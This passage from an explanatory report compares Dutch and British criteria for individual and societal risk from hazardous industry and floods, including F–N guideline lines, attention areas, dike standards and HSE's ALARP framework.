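The environment ministry set out the policy in a memorandum in 1989, and the External Safety Decree gave the limit on individual risk legal force in 2004. The limit for homes, schools and other vulnerable buildings is 1 in a million per year. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant, explains that the authorities refuse permission for any plant change or building project that would put a vulnerable building inside the contour where individual risk reaches this limit. Small offices and similar buildings may stand inside the contour if there are weighty reasons.

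A risk of this size is small compared with ordinary mortality. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a review of European practice, puts the lowest death rate in Denmark, that of girls aged six to twelve, at slightly under 1 in 10,000 per year. A plant at the limit would therefore raise these girls' annual risk of death by about 1%. TU Delft calculates that constant exposure at the limit would shorten an average life by about a day.

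The guideline for group risk is F(N) = 10⁻³/N² per site per year. It starts at N = 10 because Dutch rules define group risk as the probability that ten or more people die. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2026), the city's current policy on group risk, lists the guideline's values. The guideline is ten times higher for each kilometre of a road, railway, waterway or pipeline that carries dangerous goods.

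| Deaths, N or more | Guideline per site, per year | Guideline per kilometre of route, per year | Expected deaths per year at a site with one accident of this size, at the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.000001 |

Whether the individual limit or the guideline is stricter depends on how many people an accident would kill. Suppose a plant has one possible accident, which would kill everyone in the nearest neighbourhood. Each resident's individual risk equals the frequency of the accident, so the individual limit permits it once in a million years, however many people live there. If only ten people live there, the guideline would permit it once in 100,000 years, so the individual limit is stricter. From 32 residents upwards, the guideline is stricter,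 and for 1,000 residents it is a thousand times stricter.

The government developed the guideline for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and later extended it to every site under the European Seveso directive on major accidents, from filling stations to large chemical works. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant point out that the cost of making a site safer varies considerably between these sites, while the guideline is the same for all of them. Reaching a frequency that a small station can achieve cheaply may be very expensive for a refinery.

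### Why the slope is −2

The official reason for the slope is that the public is averse to accidents with many deaths. Most of the experiments on scale aversion do not support this, although Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant cite a 2009 study in which people worried more about rare, severe floods than the expected damage would justify.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency offers two reasons that do not depend on public feeling. A major accident can exceed the capacity of the emergency services, and it can kill so many people in one neighbourhood or workplace that the survivors cannot cope. But the agency finds no argument for a slope of exactly −2, because nobody can put numbers on these effects.

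If emergency capacity is the reason, a straight line is also the wrong shape. The agency suggests that the slope could be −1 up to about three to five deaths, which ordinary services can handle, and steeper than −2 beyond 500 to 1,000 deaths. It doubts that bending the ends of the line would change many decisions, because most Danish plants would exceed a limit in the middle of their curves.

The Danish review found limit lines for societal risk only in the Netherlands and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The Flemish line also has a slope of −2 but permits ten times the frequency that the Dutch line does. France used a table of frequency and severity classes with much the same effect. Agreement among neighbours shows that the slope is workable, but it is weak evidence that the slope is right, because the governments may have copied one another.

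### The duty to justify

The Dutch name for the guideline means "orientation value". In 1993, the environment minister defined it as a value that authorities consider when they judge whether a development is acceptable. They may approve developments that exceed the guideline, but must justify any increase in group risk, even if the risk stays below it. The External Safety Decree listed the points that a justification had to cover, and court rulings clarified what counted as a proper justification.

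Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant explain the trade-off behind this arrangement. A rule that is reasonable for most sites can have grossly disproportionate results at a few. Exceptions avoid those results, but each one requires studies and negotiation, which makes decisions slower and more expensive.

The individual limit is binding for homes and schools, so Dutch law caps each resident's own risk. Protection against a disaster that kills hundreds, however, depends on how seriously an authority takes its duty to explain its decisions.

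### What changed in 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, left the standards for individual risk unchanged, according to the regional environmental service OFGV. Its main innovation for hazardous sites is the *attention area*, a zone in which people indoors may not be adequately protected against an accident without extra measures. There are separate attention areas for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. Along the main national routes for dangerous goods, these extend 30, 200 and 300 metres respectively.

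An attention area shows where an accident could kill people indoors, even if the accident is very unlikely. Unlike an F–N curve, it doesn't require a count of the people who live there. The idea came from both houses of parliament, according to *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a government decision note published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer). It was meant to help municipalities see the danger at the start of a building plan and weigh it openly.

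The areas apply automatically. A municipality normally turns the fire and explosion areas into zones with extra building requirements, such as walls that resist fire or blast. It can exempt all or part of an area if it gives a reason, such as that the measures are unaffordable or an accident is unlikely. The zones must still include any place where the plan allows a nursery, a care home or another building whose occupants would struggle to escape.

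Authorities now use both attention areas and group risk to assess hazardous sites, although NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the national institute for public safety, said before the Act took effect that attention areas would replace group risk. Authorities must still take group risk into account inside an attention area, and the explanatory notes to the Act's main decree on environmental quality allow them to keep the old guideline as a reference. The rules of Provincie Zuid-Holland (2023), the province that includes Rotterdam, defined the guideline as the value against which authorities test calculated group risk.

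The province also limits how often anyone has to draw an F–N curve. Its guide for officials, *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2024), has a flow chart for deciding which building plans need a calculation. Close to a hazardous site, where individual risk exceeds 1 in 100 million per year, a plan needs a calculation if it adds more than 100 people or raises the population density by more than 10%. Farther out, the threshold is 500 extra people. The calculation ignores everyone beyond the distance at which the worst accident considered would kill 1% of those exposed.

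### Group risk in Rotterdam in 2026

Rotterdam has one of the largest concentrations of hazardous industry in the country, and in January 2026 its council adopted a new policy to replace one from 2011. The new policy scores a site by the largest ratio between its F–N curve and the guideline, the test that Evans and Verlander criticised. A score above 1 means "elevated group risk" and triggers a heavier duty to justify.

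For a building plan below the line, officials consider whether the project could move out of the attention area or farther from the hazard, whether fewer people could be present, and what the regional emergency services advise. For a plan above the line, they have to show that no suitable site exists elsewhere or that there is a compelling social reason to build there. They also have to compare designs. For example, placing detached houses nearer to the hazard and denser housing farther away means that fewer people live where an explosion would be deadliest.

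When a hazardous company applies for a permit and its group risk is above the line, the city requires a second calculation that includes additional safety measures. If the risk is still above the line, the authority decides whether it is acceptable. Gemeente Rotterdam aims to keep an elevated group risk from growing, but does not require a company that uses the best available techniques to bring it below the line. The authority may accept an increase in some cases.

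The policy also excludes some potential victims. Much of Rotterdam's port lies in "risk areas", where hazardous companies stand close together. The calculation for a company leaves out workers who are in both its attention area and a risk area, because its purpose is to show the danger to people outside. An explosion that would kill 100 workers at neighbouring plants, and nobody else, would add nothing to the calculated group risk. The city requires companies to keep these workers informed so that they can protect themselves, but this helps little in an explosion without warning.

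### Too strict on paper, too lenient in practice

Critics of the guideline have two complaints that seem to contradict each other. One is that it is extremely strict for large accidents. At 1,000 deaths, it permits one accident per site in a billion years, a frequency so low that some risk calculations exclude it. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the Dutch handbook on risk calculation used 1 in 100 million per year as its lowest scenario frequency. An accident that would kill 1,000 people with a probability of 1 in 200 million per year is five times as frequent as the guideline allows, but such a calculation would leave it out.

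The other complaint is that authorities can explain an exceedance away. Provincie Zuid-Holland and Rotterdam both have procedures for places where group risk is already above the line, so exceedances evidently happen. The province's instruction requires a municipality to "involve" a list of considerations in its decision, which leaves it free to decide whether to build and which measures to take. The province comments on a plan if the calculation breaks the rules, if officials have not looked at safer designs, or if they ignore the emergency services' advice. These are all faults in the reasoning, so a municipality that examines every alternative, rejects them with good arguments and builds anyway has met its obligations.

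Defenders of the line usually reply that it exists to make authorities think. This is a reasonable answer to the first complaint, because a reference value can be strict without forcing anyone to close a refinery. It answers the second only if the duty to justify decisions changes some plans. The duty does give residents information they would not otherwise have. The province requires authorities to describe the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after they have taken or rejected each measure. One example is the risk that a pressure vessel suddenly tears open after a collision or because of wear. People nearby would have no time to flee or shelter, and no measure in the surroundings could protect them. An authority that permits homes nearby must say openly that it accepts this risk.

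Standardised calculations weaken the reply somewhat. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency objected that the software that companies have had to use since 2008 relied on general failure rates. A company that installed extra safety equipment got the same result as one that did not, so companies had no incentive to improve safety. Rotterdam's second calculation must include the effects of additional measures, so it addresses this problem as far as the prescribed method can represent those effects.

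In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, Elias den Breejen (2025) observes that authorities often consider the level of group risk when they choose building requirements along transport routes, and questions whether this makes sense. Group risk may be the wrong basis for this decision because it depends on how many people live in the whole area, while the benefit of a fire-resistant wall depends on the distance to the road and on the people behind the wall.

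The pressure to build near hazards will probably grow. According to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the energy transition will bring new or larger flows of dangerous substances, such as hydrogen carriers, while the country needs more housing. The policy stated in the letter is to reduce risks at the source where possible and to limit the consequences through planning.

### Three tests for floods

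A chemical plant accident that kills 1,000 people is a remote possibility, but a flood in a Dutch dike ring could easily kill that many. The flood standards of the 1960s and 1970s limited this risk only indirectly, by requiring dikes to withstand water levels expected once in 250 years to once in 10,000 years. These standards were based largely on weighing the cost of dikes against the damage they prevent, with deaths counted only as a sum of money.

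The Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences proposed three tests in 1985, and Han Vrijling of Delft and his colleagues developed them further in papers of 1995 and 1998. TU Delft describes the tests as follows.

The test for individual risk (IR) is IR < β × 10⁻⁴ per year. The value 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, is the yearly risk of death in traffic for young men. The policy factor β depends on how freely people choose the risk and how much they benefit from it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for floods and 0.01 for a factory next door. The last value gives the industrial limit of 1 in a million per year.

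The test for societal risk applies to the whole country and adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected deaths per year:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ β × 100

Here σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly number of deaths, and k expresses how averse society is to large accidents. The proposed value of k is 3.

The economic test selects the level of protection that minimises the cost of the dikes plus the expected damage from floods. The strictest of the three tests determines how often the defences may fail.

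The values of β come from accident statistics, on the assumption that these reflect what society has decided to accept after weighing costs and benefits. That assumption is debatable, because people may tolerate a risk only because they don't know about it or cannot avoid it, and a disaster that has not yet happened does not appear in the statistics. β is best understood as a policy choice informed by the statistics.

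### How the measure penalises concentration

The effect of the standard deviation is easy to see in the town of 10,000 people, where hazard A causes independent deaths and hazard B kills everyone at once.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year, E(N) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation, σ(N) | 0.32 | 31.6 |
| E(N) + 3σ(N) | 1.05 | 95 |

By this measure, hazard B is about 90 times as bad as hazard A. If the town were the only place in the country with such a hazard, and β were 0.1 as for floods, the ceiling would be 10. Hazard A would easily meet this limit, but hazard B would meet it only if it were 90 times rarer, occurring about once in nine million years.

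For a rare event that kills N people with probability p, the expected deaths add very little to the measure, which is roughly 3N√p. To keep this constant when N is ten times larger, p must be a hundred times smaller. The measure therefore gives a limit line of slope −2, like the industrial guideline.

The measure also depends on how many places face the hazard and whether disasters strike them together. For 100 towns that face hazard B independently, the measure is about 960, or 9.6 per town, because bad years in one town coincide with good years in others. If a single event kills everyone in all 100 towns, the measure is about 9,500. Expected deaths are 10 per year in both cases.

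The formula yields the industrial guideline for 1,000 independent sites if the national ceiling is three deaths per year. But this requires β to be 0.03, while the individual limit for factories implies 0.01. With 0.01, the formula would give a line nine times stricter. The agreement therefore depends partly on a convenient choice of β.

### What the national estimates showed

Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant estimated F–N curves for the dike rings, assuming that the dikes met the standards of the time. The table lists the eight rings with the highest scores. A ring's score is the constant C for which the line C/N² just touches its curve. The last column shows the flood probability multiplied by the average number of deaths.

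| Dike ring | Yearly flood probability | Average deaths in a flood | C | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJsselmonde | 1 in 4,000 | 1,341 | 150 | 0.34 |
| South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1,566 | 103 | 0.16 |
| Island of Dordrecht | 1 in 2,000 | 393 | 39 | 0.20 |
| West Brabant | 1 in 2,800 | 452 | 39 | 0.16 |
| Voorne-Putten | 1 in 5,200 | 600 | 36 | 0.12 |
| Alblasserwaard and Vijfheerenlanden | 1 in 2,000 | 332 | 28 | 0.17 |
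| Hoeksche Waard | 1 in 2,000 | 332 | 28 | 0.17 |
| Lopiker- and Krimpenerwaard | 1 in 2,000 | 328 | 27 | 0.16 |

An industrial site at the guideline has a C of 0.001, so IJsselmonde's score is 150,000 times as high. Under the study's formula, a flood that kills at least 1,000 people there happens about once in 8,400 years. The guideline allows an industrial site to cause an accident that kills as many people at most once in a billion years.

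By contrast, expected deaths for all eight dike rings together are only about 1.5 per year, fewer than die on Dutch roads on an average day. Individual risk also looks low. In South Holland, only 1.9% of the area that could flood had an individual risk above 1 in a million per year, even without allowing for evacuation. Almost all of that area would have met the strict industrial limit, although the dike ring had the second-highest societal risk in the country.

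Adding up the study's curves for the eight rings gives a frequency of about once in 2,800 years for floods with at least 1,000 deaths, if no two rings flood together. To estimate the effect of joint floods, the study divided the country into five water systems and made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that all the rings in a system flood at once. Under that assumption, the lower reaches of the rivers, where both storm surges and high river water threaten the dikes, dominate the national risk of floods with more than 500 deaths. If one storm breached all eight rings in the table, an average of about 5,300 people would die.

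The same eight dike rings had the worst (highest) scores whether the slope was −2 or −1, though their order changed slightly.

The study also compared ways of reducing the risk in South Holland. Strengthening the dikes so that floods are ten times rarer lowers the whole F–N curve by a factor of ten. Inner dikes that divide the area into compartments might halve the number of deaths, which would reduce C to a quarter of its value. Better evacuation helps less with the largest disasters, because an evacuation can fail. At most 20% to 30% of the population could get out in time.

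### The standards the government adopted

The government proposed new flood standards in 2014, and they have been in force since 2017. They specify how often the defences may fail from any cause, instead of the water level the defences must withstand. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a chapter of a textbook on flood defences, explains how each of the three tests contributed to the standards.

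Everyone who lives behind the primary defences is entitled to an individual risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 per year, after allowing for evacuation. The permitted failure probability of the defences is this limit divided by the probability that a resident dies if a flood occurs. If a flood would kill 1% of the people present and nobody can leave in time, the permitted failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per year. If 90% of the residents can leave, it rises to 1 in 100 per year. In a deep polder where a flood would kill 10% and nobody can leave, it is 1 in 10,000 per year.

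A government advisory committee had proposed 1 in a million, the same as for industry. The textbook gives two reasons for the more lenient limit of 1 in 100,000. Floods are a more natural hazard than chemical accidents, and they threaten a much larger part of the country. The first reason will hardly convince residents, whose safety depends on dikes that the government builds. The second is stronger, since a stricter limit would require improving many more dikes. Even the lenient limit was demanding, because the actual risk exceeded it in large parts of the country, mainly along the rivers.

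For societal risk, the government compared a national F–N curve with lines of slope −2 for values of β between 0.1 and 1. The existing risk was higher than the levels usually considered acceptable. When the analysts applied standards based on the individual and economic tests, the curve fell below the line for β = 1, the most lenient in the range. That line permits a hundred times the frequency of the line for β = 0.1, the value that corresponds to the individual limit of 1 in 100,000. The government also proposed stricter standards for six areas because of their high societal risk.

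Societal risk thus served as a check on the national total and a reason to do more in a few places. TU Delft calculates that a binding limit for every dike ring would be 0.11/N², assuming 100 independent rings and β = 0.1. South Holland had a C of 103 in the earlier national estimate, so its floods would have had to become about 900 times rarer to meet that limit. They could then have occurred only about once in nine million years, whereas the strictest standards the government adopted permit failure once in 100,000 years.

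Even without the societal risk test, the other tests protect dike rings with thousands of potential victims, where that test arguably matters most. A flood that kills thousands of people usually does enormous damage, so the economic test already requires strong dikes there. According to the textbook, the new standards make a flood with more than 100 deaths 15 to 20 times less likely and reduce the economic risk by a factor of 25.

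The flood standards are also harder to dismiss than the industrial guideline because they are legal requirements. Citizens cannot successfully sue the government if it fails to meet them for lack of money, but Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant report that legal standards have been very effective in setting priorities, because a dike that fails to meet them is almost certain to be noticed.

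## British limits for major hazards

British law sets no numerical limit on the risk from a chemical plant. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires companies to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats this as the same duty as keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company that can cheaply make its plant safer must therefore do so, however safe the plant already is. HSE uses numerical criteria, including one for accidents that kill 50 or more people, but mainly to judge how much it can demand of a company.

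### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards at work. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out activities in the *unacceptable* region whatever their benefits, unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. A *tolerable* risk is one that society is willing to live with for a benefit such as jobs or electricity, provided that the company assesses the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it periodically. *Broadly acceptable* risks are about as small as those that people regard as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually require further measures unless they are reasonably practicable.

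For members of the public, the upper boundary is an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower boundary is 1 in a million. Workers have the same lower boundary, but their upper boundary is 1 in 1,000. Above the upper boundary, HSE appeals to equity, since nobody should have to bear such a high risk for the benefit of others. Below that boundary, HSE mainly weighs the cost of a measure against the harm it would prevent.

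HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 agricultural workers died, compared with 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,000 in construction. These are industry averages, so some jobs were more dangerous, but the averages are far below the limits. HSE chose the limits with the hardest-to-control activities in mind, and most industries have much lower risks.

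The lower boundary is not decisive in every case either. The average risk from gas was below 1 in a million in the late 1990s, but HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping safety checks to save money, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

### How much a company must spend

HSE takes the legal test for ALARP from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and that cost counts for less when the risk is greater. A company may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

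HSE's guides for inspectors turned this into a ratio, the *proportion factor*, which is the cost of a measure per death prevented divided by the standard value of preventing a death. Near the broadly acceptable region, HSE expected companies to accept a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2. At the boundary with the unacceptable region, it expected at least 10. Between the two, inspectors had to use their judgement. If several measures passed the test, the company had to adopt all of them, not just a much cheaper one that protected people less.

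HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* put the value of preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. COMAH, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Suppose a plant has one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and happens on average once in 10,000 years, giving an average of 0.005 deaths per year. A new safety valve that halved the frequency and lasted 20 years would prevent 0.05 deaths on average, a benefit worth £82,500. If the company had to spend up to 2 times the benefit, it would have to buy the valve at any price up to £165,000. If it had to spend up to 10 times the benefit, the limit would be £825,000. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the valve at any price above £82,500.

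The estimated accident frequency can matter as much as the factor. HSE warned inspectors that such estimates may be wrong by tenfold or more. If the accident really happens once in 1,000 years, the valve is worth £825,000 even at a factor of 1. HSE therefore told inspectors to favour precaution when the uncertainty was large or the worst case would kill many people.

### From Canvey Island to a rule for 50 deaths

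The limit for large accidents comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived around a group of hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to the islanders, and after improvements to the installations, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE treated this judgment as evidence of how much risk society would accept from a major accident. An official advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods.

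In 2001, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. A town beside a plant at this limit has about a 1% chance of such an accident in 50 years.

The ministers' decision on Canvey is, by itself, a weak basis for a national rule. The installations already existed, so ministers had to consider what it would cost to close or move them, and their decision does not show that the islanders themselves found the risk tolerable. HSE also compared F–N curves for man-made accidents with those for natural disasters. But it cautioned that the method had drawbacks and said it was using the method "in the absence of much else".

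HSE applies the rule to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all the units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A company therefore cannot meet the limit by counting each tank separately, but two companies on neighbouring sites may each reach the full limit. The rule sets one limit for a pipeline's whole length, whereas the Dutch guideline sets one for each kilometre.

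HSE also warns that the rule applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The limit is based on the risk ministers accepted from one industrial area in return for what its industries supplied, which is no reason to accept the same frequency from a dam. The warning is easy to overlook because "50 deaths, 1 in 5,000" sounds like a general principle. HSE describes all its numerical criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

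### From one point to a line

The rule for 50 deaths gives a single point on the F–N diagram and leaves open how often an accident may kill ten people or 1,000. To extend it, HSE's guide for COMAH sites assumed that the point lies on a line of slope −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line is

F(N) = 0.01/N

The imaginary plant with four possible accidents exceeded this same line by about a tenth. The line allows accidents that kill ten or more people at most once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill 1,000 or more at most once in 100,000 years.

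A line of slope −2 through the same point would be 0.5/N². It would permit accidents with ten or more deaths once in 200 years, five times as often as HSE's line, but accidents with 1,000 or more deaths only once in 2 million years, a twentieth as often. The verdict on Canvey Island does not support one slope over the other. HSE noted that the record of past accidents supports a slope of −1 for the curves of real hazards, but the choice of a limit depends on how often accidents should be allowed to happen as well as how often they do.

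HSE placed a second line a hundred times lower, at 0.0001/N, below which a site's societal risk is broadly acceptable. It also gave an upper boundary of 75,000 and a lower boundary of 520 for the total expected fatalities at a site. These figures make sense if the unit is chances per million per year. As in Høj's example, a curve that follows 0.01/N up to 1,000 deaths gives about 0.075 expected deaths per year, or 75,000 per million. The same calculation for the lower line gives about 750 per million if it runs to 1,000 deaths and 519 if it stops at 100. HSE seems to have assumed that the worst accident kills 1,000 people at a site on the upper line and 100 at a site on the lower line.

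HSE's tools for inspectors also calculated a scale-averse index, with an upper boundary of about 500,000 and a lower boundary of 2,000. An exponent of 1.4 gives fairly close values of about 520,000 and 1,900. HSE then told inspectors to rely on expected fatalities instead, because research had cast doubt on using an explicit formula for scale aversion.

In *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (2009), Kevin O'Donnell, who worked on major hazards at HSE, reports that an internal review found little evidence that society is averse to accidents simply because they kill many people. Other features, such as dread, blame and what an accident reveals about future dangers, seemed to matter more, as in most of the experiments on scale aversion. A second study for HSE found some support for considering scale aversion when officials make the final decision, but on balance advised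 against including it in the estimate of risk.

An exponent above 1 also gives developers a reason to divide a large project into smaller ones, a practice known as "salami slicing". Suppose an accident would kill 100 people on a new housing estate. At an exponent of 1.4, the estate adds 631 to the weighted harm. If the developer instead proposes four estates with 25 potential victims each, and officials score each one separately, the scores add up to only 362, although expected fatalities are the same.

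The drawback of the switch was that a site could meet the limit on expected fatalities while breaking the rule for 50 deaths. Suppose the only possible accident at a site would kill 50 people once in 1,000 years. The expected fatalities are 0.05 per year, below the boundary of 0.075, but the accident is five times as frequent as the rule permits. One of HSE's quick tools partly avoided this problem. It started from the worst accident and its frequency and assumed that the site could also have smaller accidents along a slope of −1. This raises the example site's estimate to about 0.22 deaths per year, well above the boundary. The site would pass under a more accurate calculation that included only the accident that can happen.

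### The sites above the limit

HSE estimated the societal risk around Britain's COMAH sites from information that operators had to provide. According to O'Donnell, about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the limit. Fifty sites exactly at the limit would together have an accident with at least 50 deaths about once a century, on average. These sites were above it, so the frequency would be higher if the estimates were right. However, HSE's assessments for planning lean towards caution, because HSE has to assume that a company holds all the hazardous material its permit allows, even if it normally keeps much less on site.

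Part of the difficulty is that towns have grown towards the hazards. In December 2005, explosions and fires destroyed much of the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead. When the depot opened some 40 years earlier, there were few houses and no commercial buildings nearby. Homes and businesses were later built closer to the site as activity there increased, and the planning advice for such depots did not allow for a violent explosion. In *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board called for planning decisions to consider societal risk, using limits developed by HSE and agreed nationally.

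HSE's advice on new housing relies on individual risk. HSE generally advises against a significant development where the risk is above 10 in a million per year, does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. These figures are the risk that a hypothetical resident receives a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, which is not always fatal. The advice also depends on the size of a development, so the Danish Environmental Protection Agency says it partly considers societal risk. But O'Donnell points out that the advice does not count people who already live nearby. Ten new estates could each pass the test over the years, even though together they would greatly increase the death toll of an accident.

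In April 2007, a group of government departments asked for views on taking societal risk into account. HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk* summarises the 94 responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 97% thought that societal risk should play a part in controlling hazardous sites, 91% wanted companies to consider it when choosing safety measures, and 96% wanted planning authorities to consider it when deciding what can be built. The respondents included companies, local authorities, trade unions and members of the public, but they chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion.

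Respondents agreed less about who should pay. Some companies thought it unfair to make them pay for a risk that had grown because planners let people build near their sites. If twice as many people live within reach of an accident, a safety valve prevents twice as many expected deaths. Under the ALARP test, the company may then have to buy a valve that it could previously refuse, although nothing on its site has changed. Most respondents thought that whoever increases a risk should pay for the extra protection, which here would mean the developer, although a developer has no control over the equipment inside the plant.

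HSE then tested methods around seven hazardous sites with three volunteer local planning authorities. One method was a map that marked in red any hectare with more than 0.01 expected deaths per year, where further development would be inadvisable. A hectare with 100 residents reaches that level when each has an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010 or 2011, but in 2018 Stanley and colleagues reported that there was still no agreement to use societal risk in planning. In their experience, officials did use it in some cases, such as schools and hospitals.

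In its guide for COMAH sites, HSE also told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce reductions in "purely" societal risks at existing plants. These are risks that are high only because an accident could kill many people. HSE expected companies to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and said they could make larger improvements when they replaced old equipment. It labelled the highest region of societal risk "uncomfortably high", a milder term than the "intolerable" of 2001.

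This policy is hard to reconcile with HSE's other guide, which told inspectors that a company must carry out a measure if it is reasonably practicable on the basis of societal risk alone. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1974 Act, which, as Stanley and colleagues note, does not distinguish between types of risk. They cite HSE's technical advisory group, which concluded that a company that ignores societal risk may fail to show compliance if an accident could harm more than one person. In practice, a high societal risk led inspectors to demand a more detailed risk assessment and a fuller justification, but it did not by itself lead them to force a company to act.

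### After the withdrawal of the guides

By the end of January 2026, HSE had marked both guides for inspectors as withdrawn, and it has not named a single document to replace them. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* refers companies to a general page on ALARP and to the manual that inspectors use to assess safety reports. According to Stanley and colleagues, the 2016 version of that manual calls for companies to compare both individual and societal risk with suitable criteria, but leaves them to choose and justify the criteria.

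The underlying duty has not changed. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that companies must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their effects, which for risks to people means reducing them until they are ALARP. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives. In June 2025, HSE announced that it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change the framework's principles.

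The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, in which companies work with regulators, has drafted a more detailed successor, which has been in preparation since 2021. It is a joint guideline on assessing the danger that major accidents pose to people. Jim Neilson of HSE and the consultant Carolyn Nicholls describe the method in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*. A company first lists its possible major accidents and estimates their frequencies and consequences. It then draws an F–N curve for the whole site, calculates the highest individual risk, and applies HSE's criteria to both. If the risks are tolerable, it works out which further measures are worth their cost, with an allowance for disproportion. Neilson and Nicholls also explain that HSE wrote the 2001 document to describe how it regulates, although many people mistake it for guidance written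 for industry.

The forum accepted comments on the draft until 27 February 2026, according to *CATCH Major Hazards Network* (Owens, 2025), a report of an industry meeting. A consultancy that helped to draft the guideline expected it to be published later in 2026 and thought that the regulator would then expect companies to meet it (*New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, Chemical Industry Journal).

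The line 0.01/N is more influential in practice than its history might suggest. Stanley and colleagues describe HSE's criteria as widely accepted, although no law contains them. A company that sets its own limits usually has to show that they are at least as strict.

### The British and Dutch lines

The Dutch guideline for industrial sites, 0.001/N², is stricter than the British line at every number of deaths it covers:

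| Deaths, N or more | British upper line, per year | British lower line, per year | Dutch guideline, per year | British upper line ÷ Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

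The ratio in the last column is 10 × N. It grows with the death toll because the Dutch line is steeper. HSE directly chose only the British figure for 50 deaths, and the others depend on the assumed slope.

The Dutch guideline is closer to the lower British line, and the two coincide at ten deaths. The Dutch limit on individual risk for homes, 1 in a million per year, likewise matches the level at which HSE starts to regard a risk as broadly acceptable. A site that just meets both Dutch values would normally satisfy HSE by following good practice.

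British and Dutch limits have different legal roles, so the gap between them does not mean that British plants are up to 10,000 times as dangerous as Dutch ones. In the Netherlands, the individual limit for homes is binding, and authorities must refuse plans that exceed it, but the guideline for group risk is not binding. In Britain, a company whose plant exceeds an upper limit can hardly use cost as a reason not to reduce the risk. Below that limit, the company must still keep improving the plant until it can show that the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

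For example, the Netherlands and Britain could both allow a plant where an accident that kills ten people is expected once in 50,000 years. This frequency is twice the Dutch guideline, so the Dutch authority would have to justify a permit. In Britain the risk is near the bottom of the tolerable region, and the discussion would be about which further safety measures the company can afford.

The duty to keep reducing risks makes up for some of the difference between the lines, but probably not much of it for the largest accidents. If an accident at a site would kill 1,000 people and its frequency is exactly at the British limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, the expected fatalities are 0.01 per year, or 0.2 over 20 years. Preventing those expected deaths would be valued at only £330,000, or £3.3 million with a disproportion factor of 10. Including the property damage and clean-up costs avoided would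 raise the figure. Still, a company that could prevent the accident only by rebuilding its plant for £100 million would have a good case that the cost was grossly disproportionate, and the risk could remain far above the Dutch guideline.

To find out which country's plants are safer, one would have to calculate the risks of actual plants in both countries by the same method and compare them.

### A million people at low risk

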